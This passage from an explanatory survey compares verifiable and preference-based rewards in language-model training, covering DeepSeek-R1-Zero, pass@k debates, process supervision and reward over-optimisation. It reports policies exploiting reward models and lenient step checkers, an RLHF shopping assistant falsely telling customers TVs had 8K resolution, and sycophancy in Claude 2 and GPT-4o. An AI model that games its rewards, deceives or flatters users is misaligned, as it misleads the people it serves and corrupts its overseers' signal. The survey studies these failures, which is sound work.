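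Tolerance to reward errors also varies by model. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment that reversed the rewards for 40% of mathematics questions. Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without errors. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% of rewards were reversed, although J was still 0.4. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) found a similar difference and reported that Llama fitted wrong mathematics answers nearly as fast as right ones. Qwen's tolerance may therefore be unusual, but of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model.

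### When every answer fails

Even a perfect verifier provides no training signal when all the sampled answers to a problem are wrong, which is known as the sparse reward problem. If a policy solves a problem with probability p, the chance that G samples all fail is (1 − p)^G. With 16 samples, that chance is 19% when p is 10%, 85% when p is 1%, and 98% when p is 0.1%.

More samples help, but a problem with a success rate of one in a thousand needs an average of a thousand attempts for each success. Developers can give programs partial credit for the share of tests passed. They can also choose easier problems, but the model then gets less practice on the ones it cannot yet solve.

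Preference data has a different weakness, noisy labels. A prompt the model cannot answer correctly can still produce a useful label, because a person can usually say which of two bad answers is better. Liu and colleagues show that, for a given difference between two responses, a comparison provides information in proportion to q(1 − q), where q is the chance that a rater picks the first. This is greatest when the rater is equally likely to pick either response. Right-or-wrong rewards behave similarly, so both signals are weak when the result is nearly certain.

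The remedies differ, however. Developers can collect more preference labels to average out random mistakes, or use the methods Liu and colleagues review for choosing more informative pairs and more reliable raters. Rechecking a group in which every answer is wrong would only confirm that result.

### The DeepSeek-R1-Zero experiment

In 2025, DeepSeek showed with DeepSeek-R1-Zero how much a strong base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, could improve with only rule-based rewards. A fixed template required the model to put its reasoning and its answer in separate pairs of tags. The reward was the equally weighted sum of an accuracy score and a format score. The accuracy score came from answer keys for mathematics and from a compiler and test cases for code. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the team avoided learned reward models for reasoning because it had seen policies exploit them in large training runs.

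Each training step used 32 questions with 16 answers each, or about 5.3 million answers over 10,400 steps. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a school competition with whole-number answers, average accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of several answers to each question raised it to 86.7%. The first version of DeepSeek's paper reported 71.0% instead of 77.9%, so older accounts often give the lower figure, and *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) does too.

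The model wrote longer and longer responses throughout training. It increasingly checked its own steps and tried alternative approaches, and at one point its use of the word "wait" rose suddenly. DeepSeek had not rewarded any of these behaviours directly. Accuracy and response length both jumped after step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum length to 65,536 tokens.

The model's responses were also hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese, and the accuracy score did not penalise either problem. When DeepSeek later trained R1, it added a reward for keeping to one language, even though this slightly reduced performance.

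Sparse reward was probably less of an obstacle for R1-Zero than it would have been for a weaker model. If every training question had been as hard for the base model as an average AIME problem, only about 7% of the groups of sampled answers would have contained no correct answer at the start. The base model could already solve some of these problems, which raises the question of how much the training added.

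### New ability or greater reliability

Researchers often study this question with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A pass@1 of 1% on a problem therefore corresponds to a pass@256 of 92%.

Suppose a test has two problems and a base model solves each of them 1% of the time. After training, the model solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second. Its pass@1 has risen from 1% to 45%, but its pass@256 has fallen from 92% to 50%. Someone who wants a single answer would much prefer the trained model, even though it can solve fewer problems.

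In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested models on mathematics, programming and questions about images. Models trained with RLVR solved more problems than their base models when k, the number of attempts per problem, was small, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them as k increased. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems than its trained version at k = 128.

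A base model might reach the right number by luck, so Yue and colleagues read its reasoning on the hardest problems it had solved. For 24 of 25 such problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, at least one response contained valid reasoning. They also found that the trained models' solutions were already fairly likely under the base models. They concluded that RLVR had made existing solutions easier to sample without producing new ways of reasoning.

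Training on a stronger model's outputs increased the range of problems a model could solve. For smaller models, DeepSeek also got better results from this approach than from reinforcement learning. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* reports that a 32-billion-parameter model trained on R1's outputs scored 72.6% on AIME 2024, compared with 47.0% for one trained directly with reinforcement learning.

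These findings concern what a model can do within a realistic number of attempts. Only a solution with zero probability is strictly out of reach of training, and language models give almost any text some tiny probability. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random typing would produce a proof with enough attempts. If training raises the chance of a solution from one in a billion to one in two, the base model would almost never have produced that solution in practice, even if it was in some sense "already present".

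### Gains from spurious rewards

Later in 2025, Shao and colleagues reported in *Spurious Rewards* that rewards unrelated to correctness could also raise test scores. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, for which J is zero. Gupta and Joshi report that its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 with correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse, and Qwen's gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer test.

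Shao and colleagues attributed the gains to clipping, GRPO's limit on how far each update can move a token's probability. They argued that clipping under random rewards strengthens habits the model already has, such as reasoning in code. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how widely the model spreads probability across responses.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) offers a different explanation, that the model had already seen the test during pretraining. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of them word for word or nearly so, while Llama-3.1-8B completed 3.8%. On a new benchmark that the model could not have memorised, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) identified layers in the network that it links to the recall of memorised answers.

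Shao and colleagues also trained the model on wrong answers and found that it came within 5% of a model trained on right ones. Zhu and Kang rechecked the answers labeled wrong and found that at least 16% were correct. After they removed the correct ones, the gap on MATH-500 grew to 9%, and training on the remaining answers worked no better than rewarding the model for putting any answer in a box. This weakens the evidence from wrong answers, but not the result with random rewards, which did not use an answer key.

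Researchers still disagree about the cause. The experiments show that a higher score on an old benchmark is weak evidence that a model has learned from its verifier, especially for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Correct rewards may still be necessary, since random rewards worked poorly on newer problems and with other models.

### Evidence from 2026

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to overcome the limit that Yue and colleagues had observed. They sampled 256 answers to each training problem to measure how hard it was for the model. They then fine-tuned the model on a teacher's solutions to twenty problems, ten that it solved only after about 32 attempts and ten just beyond its reach at 256. After that, they ran ordinary GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty. They repeated the whole process three times.

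Averaged over five models and three tests, the new method raised pass@256 by 9.8 points over the base models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. Of the 538 problems that the base models had failed to solve in 256 attempts, the new method made 226 solvable.

The result shows that a pipeline containing RLVR can extend a model's range, but the teacher's solutions may have supplied the new methods. That would agree with what Yue and colleagues found about learning from stronger models. The average change for ordinary RLVR was small, but individual results varied widely. Without a teacher, it raised Qwen3-8B's pass@256 on AIME 2025 from 12.2% to 36.7%, but it lowered a Llama model's pass@256 on MATH-500 from 73.6% to 55.4%. Cai and colleagues' results are therefore evidence against the claim that RLVR never increases coverage, but they also include examples of the narrowing that Yue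 and colleagues described.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, asked which of a trained model's choices account for its higher accuracy. Training had raised the pass@1 of Qwen3-4B-Base from 10.0% to 19.3% on 120 AIME problems. The researchers let the base model write each response, but whenever the two models disagreed about the most likely next token, they used the trained model's choice. This replaced only about 4% of tokens and raised pass@1 to 18.4%, achieving 90.5% of the improvement from training.

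One of these choices was simply to begin with "Alright", and making the base model do the same recovered 35% of the improvement. But inserting "Wait" by a fixed rule lowered accuracy to 4.5%, even though the trained model often used the word. Zhang and colleagues also made the base model favour its own most likely responses more strongly. This brought no consistent gain on AIME, so greater confidence alone could not reproduce the effect of training in this model.

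With 256 attempts, the base model solved 61.6% of the problems and the trained model 61.4%, so training did not widen the range of problems the model could solve. The combination of the two solved 67.5%. Its lead over the trained model was statistically significant, but its lead over the base model fell just short of significance. Zhang and colleagues do not conclude that training created solutions the base model could never have found. Their result shows that a trained model's decisions can be useful on problems it does not solve by itself, and the trained model's own pass@k cannot measure this.

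## Telling the two signals apart in hard cases

In the RLHF Book's *Lecture 8*, Lambert says that preferences "are what we reach for when there is no right answer". This rule treats choosing the better of two poems as a matter of preference and checking whether a program passes its tests as a matter of correctness. It is less helpful for a doctor's grade, a customer's purchase or a valid proof of the wrong statement, because "preference versus correctness" combines several distinctions that often go together but don't have to.

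### Five distinctions

One distinction is whether the verdict comes from a person, a model, a program or an event in the world. People often judge correctness, as a teacher does when marking a proof, and preference training may involve no people if a language model makes the choices. *Iterated Decomposition* (2023) treats the choice of supervisor and the availability of a right answer as separate questions. In its experiments, the developer supervised the model's reasoning and also had the right answers.

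A verdict can also compare two responses or grade one by itself. A thumbs-up is a grade, and some training methods use such marks directly. *RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) notes that these marks resemble a verifier's pass or fail, except that people don't state their reasons for giving them. For example, the most popular comment is the funniest one in some Reddit forums but tends to be the most correct one on a mathematics site. Programs can make comparisons too, such as by timing two sorting functions to see which is faster.

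The scorer for either signal may be learned from examples or programmed with explicit rules. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a learned scorer of correctness, a language model trained to find errors in mathematical proofs. A rule that limits replies to 200 words because users dislike long ones is a programmed scorer of preference.

Scores can apply to the steps of the work or only to its result. Step scorers are often learned models, but they don't have to be. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes a system that checks each step against its declared input and output types.

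Finally, people can judge a response before or after they know its consequences. A student can rate advice about which course to take right after the conversation or after finishing the course. Both ratings are the student's opinion, but the student has much more information when giving the later one.

### Scoring steps or results

Process supervision rewards the steps leading to a result, while outcome supervision rewards only the result. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared them on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, using a 70-billion-parameter model. In the outcome-based approach, the model trained on its own solutions that reached the right answer. In the process-based approach, it learned to imitate solutions written by people. Annotators also marked the first major mistake in 1,560 of the model's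 solutions, and a process reward model learned from these labels to predict whether all the steps so far were correct.

Outcome-based and process-based training led to similar rates of wrong answers, 23.5% and 22.3%. The quality of the reasoning differed more. The best model trained directly on final answers alone made reasoning mistakes in 12.4% of the solutions where it reached the right answer, compared with 3.8% for a model trained against the process reward model. These figures are rough because annotators often disagreed. The rates fall to 2.1% and 0.5% if a mistake counts only when both annotators saw it, and rise to 22.8% and 7.1% if one annotator is enough.

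Uesato and colleagues also trained a reward model to predict only whether the final answer would be right. Its predictions unexpectedly agreed more closely with the annotators' step labels than with the labels it had trained on. Using it as the reward cut the rate of faulty reasoning from 12.4% to 5.5% without any step labels. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) deliberately uses a similar effect. It rewards a verifier only for judging final results correctly, which also makes the verifier better at checking steps.

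Six months after Uesato's study, *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) found a clear advantage for process supervision, using a stronger model, harder problems and many more labels. Labelers marked 800,000 steps as positive, negative or neutral. A process reward model learned to estimate the chance that each step was correct, and multiplied these chances to score a solution. A ten-step solution with a chance of 0.98 at every step scores 0.82, but if the chance for one step is only 0.3, the score falls to 0.25.

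The process reward model picked a solution with the right answer for 78.2% of 500 competition problems when choosing among many solutions to each. On recent science and mathematics exams, it did so for 72.9% of problems, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained on outcomes. The two models had trained on different data, so Lightman and colleagues also trained smaller reward models on identical sets of solutions, and process supervision again did better. They did not use any of these models to train a policy, so the results show only that step labels made reward models better at picking correct solutions.

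In both studies, people judged the steps and a program could check the answers. Lightman and colleagues wrote that there was no simple way to automate the step labels. Process supervision therefore looked like a kind of human feedback, but step labels no longer always come from people. *A Strong MoE Is All You Need for Process Supervision* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists several other sources, including automated checks, a model's own uncertainty, and rollouts, which estimate a step's value by completing the solution many times from that point.

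Deng and colleagues use a model that sends each token to a few of its many subnetworks, called experts. They rate a step higher when the model assigns more probability to the experts it chooses and when this probability varies less within the step. A process reward model trained on these ratings helped other models find and revise weak steps. It matched or beat two other automatic methods in all 30 combinations of model and task, with average gains of 1.4 to 1.7 points over the better of the two.

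Automatic step rewards can have different effects from human ones. Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, trained a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters on GSM8K. Their program rewarded the model according to the share of its steps that matched a calculation in the reference solution. This raised accuracy to 63.7%, compared with 53.8% when the program rewarded only the final answer. But in a sample of 45 questions, only 22% of the solutions had valid reasoning overall, compared with 40% when only the final answer was rewarded. The model wrote long solutions that often contradicted themselves. Giving the final answer a weight of 10% reduced accuracy to 61.1% but raised the share of valid reasoning to 60%.

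This is nearly the reverse of Uesato and colleagues' finding that process supervision improved the reasoning much more than the answers. The experiment is small, but a plausible explanation is that Uesato's annotators judged whether the solution so far was correct, while Palandye's program checked only whether a number appeared in the reference solution.

It is also unclear how much advantage step rewards have in principle. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that learning from outcomes is statistically no harder than learning from steps, up to a factor polynomial in the number of steps. The proof assumes that the training data covers the relevant situations well enough. They suggest that any gap seen in experiments probably comes from the training algorithms. But a polynomial factor can be large in practice. For a task with 100 steps, a factor equal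 to the square of the number of steps would be 10,000.

Step rewards can also teach a policy to prefer a worse action. If one action leads to success 80% of the time and another 60%, but the second earns more step rewards along the way, training on step rewards would favour the second. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) proves that step rewards are guaranteed to preserve the best behaviour only if they rank the best action above every worse one.

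Policies can also exploit errors in learned step scorers, so *VeriGate* (2026) advises against relying on them as the main reward. According to Gupta and Joshi, it avoided this problem by consulting the step scorer only when every sampled answer failed, which is when an answer key provides no signal. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) reports that, in experiments with a 4-billion-parameter model, the policy exploited step checkers that were too lenient, while checkers that were too strict only weakened the signal.

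### Judging before or after the consequences

Raters in RLHF often have to guess how useful a response will turn out to be, so an assistant can get better ratings by making raters too optimistic. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether collecting feedback after the consequences are known would remove this incentive. Their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, shows the judge a simulated outcome before asking for a choice.

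The main experiment used a simulated online shop. A customer wanted a product with a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution. The assistant could see a table of features and prices for three products, but the customer had to ask about them. The customer then bought one product or none. In ordinary RLHF, the judge compared two such conversations immediately, whereas in RLHS the judge was first shown how the purchase had turned out. A language model, Llama-3.1-70B, acted as the customer, the judge and the simulator, and produced 10,000 comparisons for training. The simulator did not rely on what the assistant had said, so a false claim could not improve the outcome shown to the judge.

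Liang and colleagues also measured true utility, or how well the customer actually did. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product without the required feature scored −1. Buying a suitable product scored the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying $500 when $400 would have been enough scored 0.8. During ordinary RLHF, satisfaction rose while true utility fell below zero. In one example, the assistant trained with ordinary RLHF claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. The assistant trained with hindsight correctly said that none of the options had 8K resolution.

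Liang and colleagues then had 200 people shop with one of the two assistants. Participants rated the assistant before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement, and buyers could return the product.

| Measure | Ordinary RLHF | RLHS |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
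| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings differed little between an assistant that helped people and one that misled them. However, participants who bought nothing received no further information, so their second ratings could not reflect whether the assistant had discouraged them from buying a good product.

RLHS still trains on a judge's preferences, but the judge is better informed. In this shop, the researchers could have used true utility as a programmed reward, because they had set the customers' requirements and knew every product's features. Hindsight is more useful when no such reward can be programmed, but the simulator would then have to predict the consequences instead of looking them up, and it could get them wrong.

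### The argument that the split is empty

People also influence the verdicts of a program, since someone has to write the tests, compile the answer key or translate a theorem into Lean. This suggests an argument that there is no real difference between the two signals:

1. Every verifier applies a standard that people chose.
2. Any verdict based on that standard therefore depends on human judgement.
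3. A reward that depends on human judgement is a preference reward.

There is good evidence for the first premise. Gupta and Joshi point out that developers must choose what to reward, such as whether a right answer reached through faulty reasoning should count. *Where the Verifier Fails* describes every step of verification as a design decision. The premise holds even for Lean, which leaves no room for opinion about whether a formal proof is valid. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) audited five sets of formal theorems and reported 4,833 possible defects, 398 of which they confirmed mechanically. Some theorems, for example, were true only because nothing could satisfy their assumptions.

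The same problem has affected proofs of open questions. In November 2025, Harmonic's AI system Aristotle proved a version of Problem 124 from the mathematician Paul Erdős's list of questions. In Nguyễn's 2025 discussion *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard asked for someone familiar with the problem to confirm the formal statement "before everyone goes crazy". Mindplex's *Harmonic's AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes Terence Tao's explanation that Erdős had omitted a key assumption, which made the problem a consequence of a known result. The proof was valid, but it solved an easier problem than the intended one.

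A similar question arose with Problem 728 in January 2026. According to *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026), the first proof settled one reading of a vague statement. Forum participants then identified the version they thought Erdős had meant, and Aristotle proved it two days after the first announcement. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) notes that the original wording made the problem trivial because it lacked an upper bound.

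The second premise is true in one sense, because a different formal statement could lead to a different verdict. But once people have fixed the statement, their opinion of a particular proof doesn't affect the verdict. For *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a benchmark of open problems, one author checked that each of 18 automatically translated conjectures matched the original question. Anyone can now use Lean to check a proposed proof without asking that author. InstructGPT's contractors had written instructions as their standard, but they still had to judge every comparison themselves, and they often disagreed.

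A reward model complicates this reply. Developers usually stop changing it before they train the policy, so people have made all their judgements by then. But they judged particular responses and did not state a rule that settles new ones, so the reward model has to predict what they would have thought of those.

Verifiers can also change during training. If developers notice that bad programs are passing, they may add more tests. Adding tests is a new judgement, but the tests apply equally to every later program. If developers instead added a test to reject each program they disliked, they would in effect be judging each program themselves.

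The third premise treats all human judgement as preference. Someone who writes 77 in an answer key is judging arithmetic, not expressing a preference between responses. The difference is smaller if, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue, preference labels are judgements against a standard. A rater may also be trying to decide what is true. But a confident or charming tone can sway a rater in a response's favour, while it has no effect on an answer key.

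The argument therefore shows that people can set the wrong standard, but not that the two signals are the same.

### Where hard cases fall

This difference suggests a test for hard cases: could a response get a better verdict by changing someone's mind about it?

Unit tests written by a person usually pass this test for verifiability, since a program can't pass them by being persuasive. They may still reflect their author's tastes, for example by requiring exact wording in an error message, and they may leave out important cases. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) studies checks where failure is reliable evidence of an error, but success does not establish that the whole response is correct.

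A medical answer key set by a panel is also verifiable. Suppose five of seven doctors choose treatment A and two choose B. The key lists A, so every response that recommends B scores 0, and the reward doesn't reflect the doctors' disagreement. The score shows whether a response agrees with the majority, which may be wrong. If the doctors instead graded each response, they would be judging the response itself, and a well-written argument for B might change their minds.

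A proof can pass the Lean checker even if its formal statement mistranslates the original question. The reward is then verifiable but based on the wrong statement, and training on it would make the policy better at proving that wrong statement. Asking more people to judge the proof would not help unless one of them noticed the mistranslation.

A forecast that resolves next month can be scored against what happens, so the reward is verifiable. Suppose the penalty is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 70% has a penalty of 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. If the true chance is 70%, the average penalty is 0.21, compared with 0.30 for a forecast of 100%. Honest forecasts therefore do best on average, but the reward is noisy because the overconfident forecast would do better on this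 question 70% of the time. If people instead rated forecasts today, they would be rating how convincing the forecasts sounded.

Some forecasting questions, such as whether a ceasefire has "held", need a person to judge the outcome. The reward is still verifiable if the rules clearly define in advance what counts as each outcome and the person's judgment does not depend on the forecast.

When a program records a thumbs-up, a merged code change or a sale, it records a person's decision, which the response may have influenced. These signals can all look verifiable because a program can record them without error. *What is RLVR?*, a 2026 online textbook by Kyars, includes "checkable task outcomes" among verifiable rewards, and a sale is checkable.

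A thumbs-up is the simplest of these cases, since it records a user's opinion of one response. A merged code change contains more information, because the project's maintainers may have run tests and read the code before accepting it. The test results are verifiable, but the decision to merge is a judgement that a persuasive description could affect. Developers can use the test results and the merge decision as separate rewards.

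A sale shows that the customer decided to buy, usually before using the product. In Liang's experiment, an assistant could have increased sales by lying about the televisions. Even if the developer cares only about sales, the assistant earns the reward by influencing a person's choice. A decision to keep the product is still the customer's judgement, but it is based on more experience and is harder for the assistant to influence.

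From here on, a reward is verifiable if people decide what counts as a pass before the policy responds, and each verdict follows from that standard rather than from anyone's opinion of the response. It is a preference reward if the verdict is someone's judgement of the response, or a model's prediction of that judgement. The judgement can be a comparison, a grade or an action such as a purchase. It can also be about correctness, as with the step labels that Lightman and colleagues collected. A language model that compares answers with a reference counts as a verifier because the reference determines the correct verdict, even if a response can sometimes fool the model. A model that scores responses against written criteria falls between the two, and is closer to a verifier when the criteria leave less to its judgement.

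## What goes wrong when models are trained to be preferred

A preference reward can go wrong because the reward model predicts people's choices badly, or because it correctly predicts that people will choose the worse response. More labels help with the first problem, but with the second they just make the reward model learn people's mistakes more precisely.

### How over-optimisation happens

Suppose that longer answers in the training data tend to be better because they contain more information. The reward model learns to score longer answers higher. At first, training makes the policy's answers both longer and better. Once they contain everything useful, any extra length is padding, but the predicted score keeps rising, a problem called over-optimisation. The reward model hasn't learned to penalise padding because the starting model rarely padded its answers, so the labels include few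 examples of it.

Measuring the real quality of responses directly would require people to judge them at every stage of training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. They had it label 100,000 pairs of responses, then used the labels to train smaller "proxy" reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against a proxy and used the gold model's score as the measure of real quality.

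They optimised in two ways. One was ordinary reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, which leaves the policy unchanged, draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the starting and optimised policies. The gold scores fitted these curves:

- best-of-n: gold score = d × (α − γd)
- reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − γ log d)

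The constant α sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and γ sets how soon it starts to fall. With best-of-n, if α is 1 and γ is 0.25, the gold score peaks at 1 when d is 2, which takes about 150 samples. At about 22,000 samples, d is 3 and the gold score has fallen to 0.75. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 samples, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

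Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to errors that grow as responses become less like the ones the proxy was trained on, as in the example of length. Random error in the proxy can't explain it. If the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise with the same variance as the gold score, a response that scores 2 points above average on the proxy will be about 1 point above average on the gold model, so choosing a higher proxy score still gives a better response on average. Larger proxies had a smaller γ, so their scores held up better under optimisation.

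The gold model's choices were correct by definition, so the experiment measured only the damage from predicting those choices badly. Gao and colleagues point out that it did not cover cases where labellers choose responses that only appear to do what they want.

### What later work confirms and revises

The experiment used GPT-3 models, which are now obsolete, but the same rise and fall has appeared elsewhere. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve found for reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods, which have no separate reward model. It used win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of a gold score. Correcting for length did not fix the problem and may have made it worse.

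Gao and colleagues found that more labels helped, but had no clear formula for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) give one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The best gold score they could reach grew roughly with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons, even when random noise reversed a third of the labels.

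This growth is very slow. If the improvement were exactly proportional to √(log M), going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would make it only 1.4 times as large, and doubling it from the same starting point would take about 130 billion. The theory also implies that developers should let the policy's KL divergence grow only with the logarithm of the number of labels. Aouad and colleagues tested the law by selecting and reweighting sampled responses. They left tests with human labels and policy training to future work.

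### Holding over-optimisation back

The simplest remedy is to stop training early, but developers cannot tell when to stop from the proxy score, because it is still rising when quality peaks. They need another measure, such as new human judgements of the latest responses.

In experiments by Gao and colleagues, a KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, and it did not raise the score the policy could reach at a given distance. They caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

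*Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) compared a well-tuned KL penalty with a method that rewards varied responses and has no reference model. Training with the penalty stayed stable. With the other method, a 2.8-billion-parameter model over-optimised severely at a KL divergence that caused no immediate collapse in models with 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. The safe limit on KL divergence may therefore differ between models.

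Ensembles use several reward models, whose scores tend to diverge on unfamiliar responses. Suppose three models score a plain answer 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, and a padded answer 0.2, 0.4 and 3.0. The padded answer has the higher average, 1.2 against 1.0, but the lower minimum, 0.2 against 0.9. Training on the minimum therefore favours the plain answer. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) reports that cautious scoring of this kind nearly eliminated over-optimisation in best-of-n sampling, where it improved performance by up to 70%, and reduced over-optimisation in PPO. Running several reward models takes a lot of computing resources, but *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) found that one model with three output layers did about as well as three separate models.

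Fresh labels address the cause more directly. After some training, people compare the policy's latest responses, and developers train a new reward model on these labels before continuing. If padding has appeared, raters can now mark it down. Gao and colleagues estimated from their curve that four rounds should give about 2.4 times the improvement of a single round over the same total distance, if that distance is where the single round would peak and α and γ stay the same in every round.

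Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested four rounds of RLHF on small models, again with a gold model in place of people. Over-optimisation decreased from round to round, but for most methods the gains faded after the third round, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth. Training each new reward model on the labels from every round so far worked much better than the alternatives. Restarting the policy from its original state each round also helped, because policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from early over-optimisation.

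None of these remedies corrects a mistake that raters consistently make. If raters prefer flattering answers, every reward model in an ensemble will learn to reward flattery, and collecting new labels will reinforce the error.

### Where sycophancy comes from

Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) examined whether raters reward it. The researchers used GPT-4 to label 15,000 pairs of responses from an Anthropic preference dataset on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and estimated how much each feature affected raters' choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features. Raters also rewarded truthfulness, and no single feature changed a response's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points.

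Training can exaggerate a small bias like this, just as it can exaggerate a majority's lead. If a flattering response beats an otherwise equal one 56% of the time, its reward advantage is 0.24. With a KL penalty weight of 0.1, a policy that flatters users half the time before training would do so 92% of the time afterward.

Sharma and colleagues also tested the reward model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2. They wrote prompts stating 266 common misconceptions and generated persuasive replies that agreed with them. The reward model scored these replies above a bare correction 95% of the time, partly because the bare corrections gave no explanation. Corrections that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the persuasive replies, but for the hardest misconceptions the persuasive reply still scored higher 45% of the time.

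Crowdworkers who could not look anything up also tended to prefer the explained corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. This helps separate the two causes. More labels should help where people prefer the truth but the reward model doesn't score it higher, but where people can't tell which reply is true, the extra labels will contain the same mistakes.

Optimising against this reward model had mixed effects. During reinforcement learning, Claude 2 became more likely to praise work that the user liked and to repeat the user's mistakes. Best-of-n sampling with the same reward model, starting from a different policy, reduced some kinds of sycophancy. Sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so preference training was not its only source.

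*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) traced sycophancy through 13 versions of open models, from base models to finished releases. Base models rarely dropped an answer when the user objected, but every post-trained version sometimes did. When the user suggested a different answer, most post-trained models gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones. These tests measure changes in answers, and Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) point out in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* that research on sycophancy has not examined how people perceive the responses.

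Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when optimisation increases sycophancy. They compared how public reward models scored 64 responses that agreed with a user's false belief and 64 that corrected it. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing responses had the higher average score. Best-of-n sampling made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the others.

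Strong optimisation can favour a type of response that scores worse on average. Suppose every correction scores 1, while 99% of agreeing responses score 0 and the other 1% score 2. Corrections score far higher on average. But if the policy starts out agreeing half the time and the KL penalty weight is 0.1, the optimal policy agrees more than 99% of the time, almost always with a response that scores 2.

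Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward of any response that agrees with a false belief. They derive the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing sycophancy. In the example of the 56% preference, this would be 0.24, which exactly cancels the advantage. They have not tested this minimal penalty in training, though they cite earlier work in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy in best-of-n sampling. The method requires a reliable way to detect agreement with false beliefs, and a policy could learn to exploit the detector's errors.

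They suspect that sycophancy will be worse when users rate the answers to their own prompts, because a user who holds a false belief may prefer to see it confirmed. OpenAI had already run into trouble with ratings from users.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

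OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including correctness, safety and whether users like the responses. The update added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

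Giving user ratings more weight can make a flattering answer outscore a frank one. Suppose the primary signal scores the frank answer 1 point higher, and user ratings score the flattering answer 2 points higher. If the primary signal has 80% of the weight and ratings have the other 20%, the frank answer wins by 0.4. If the primary signal has only 60%, the flattering answer wins by 0.2. The ratings may accurately record what users liked, in which case collecting more of them would not help. In an earlier statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

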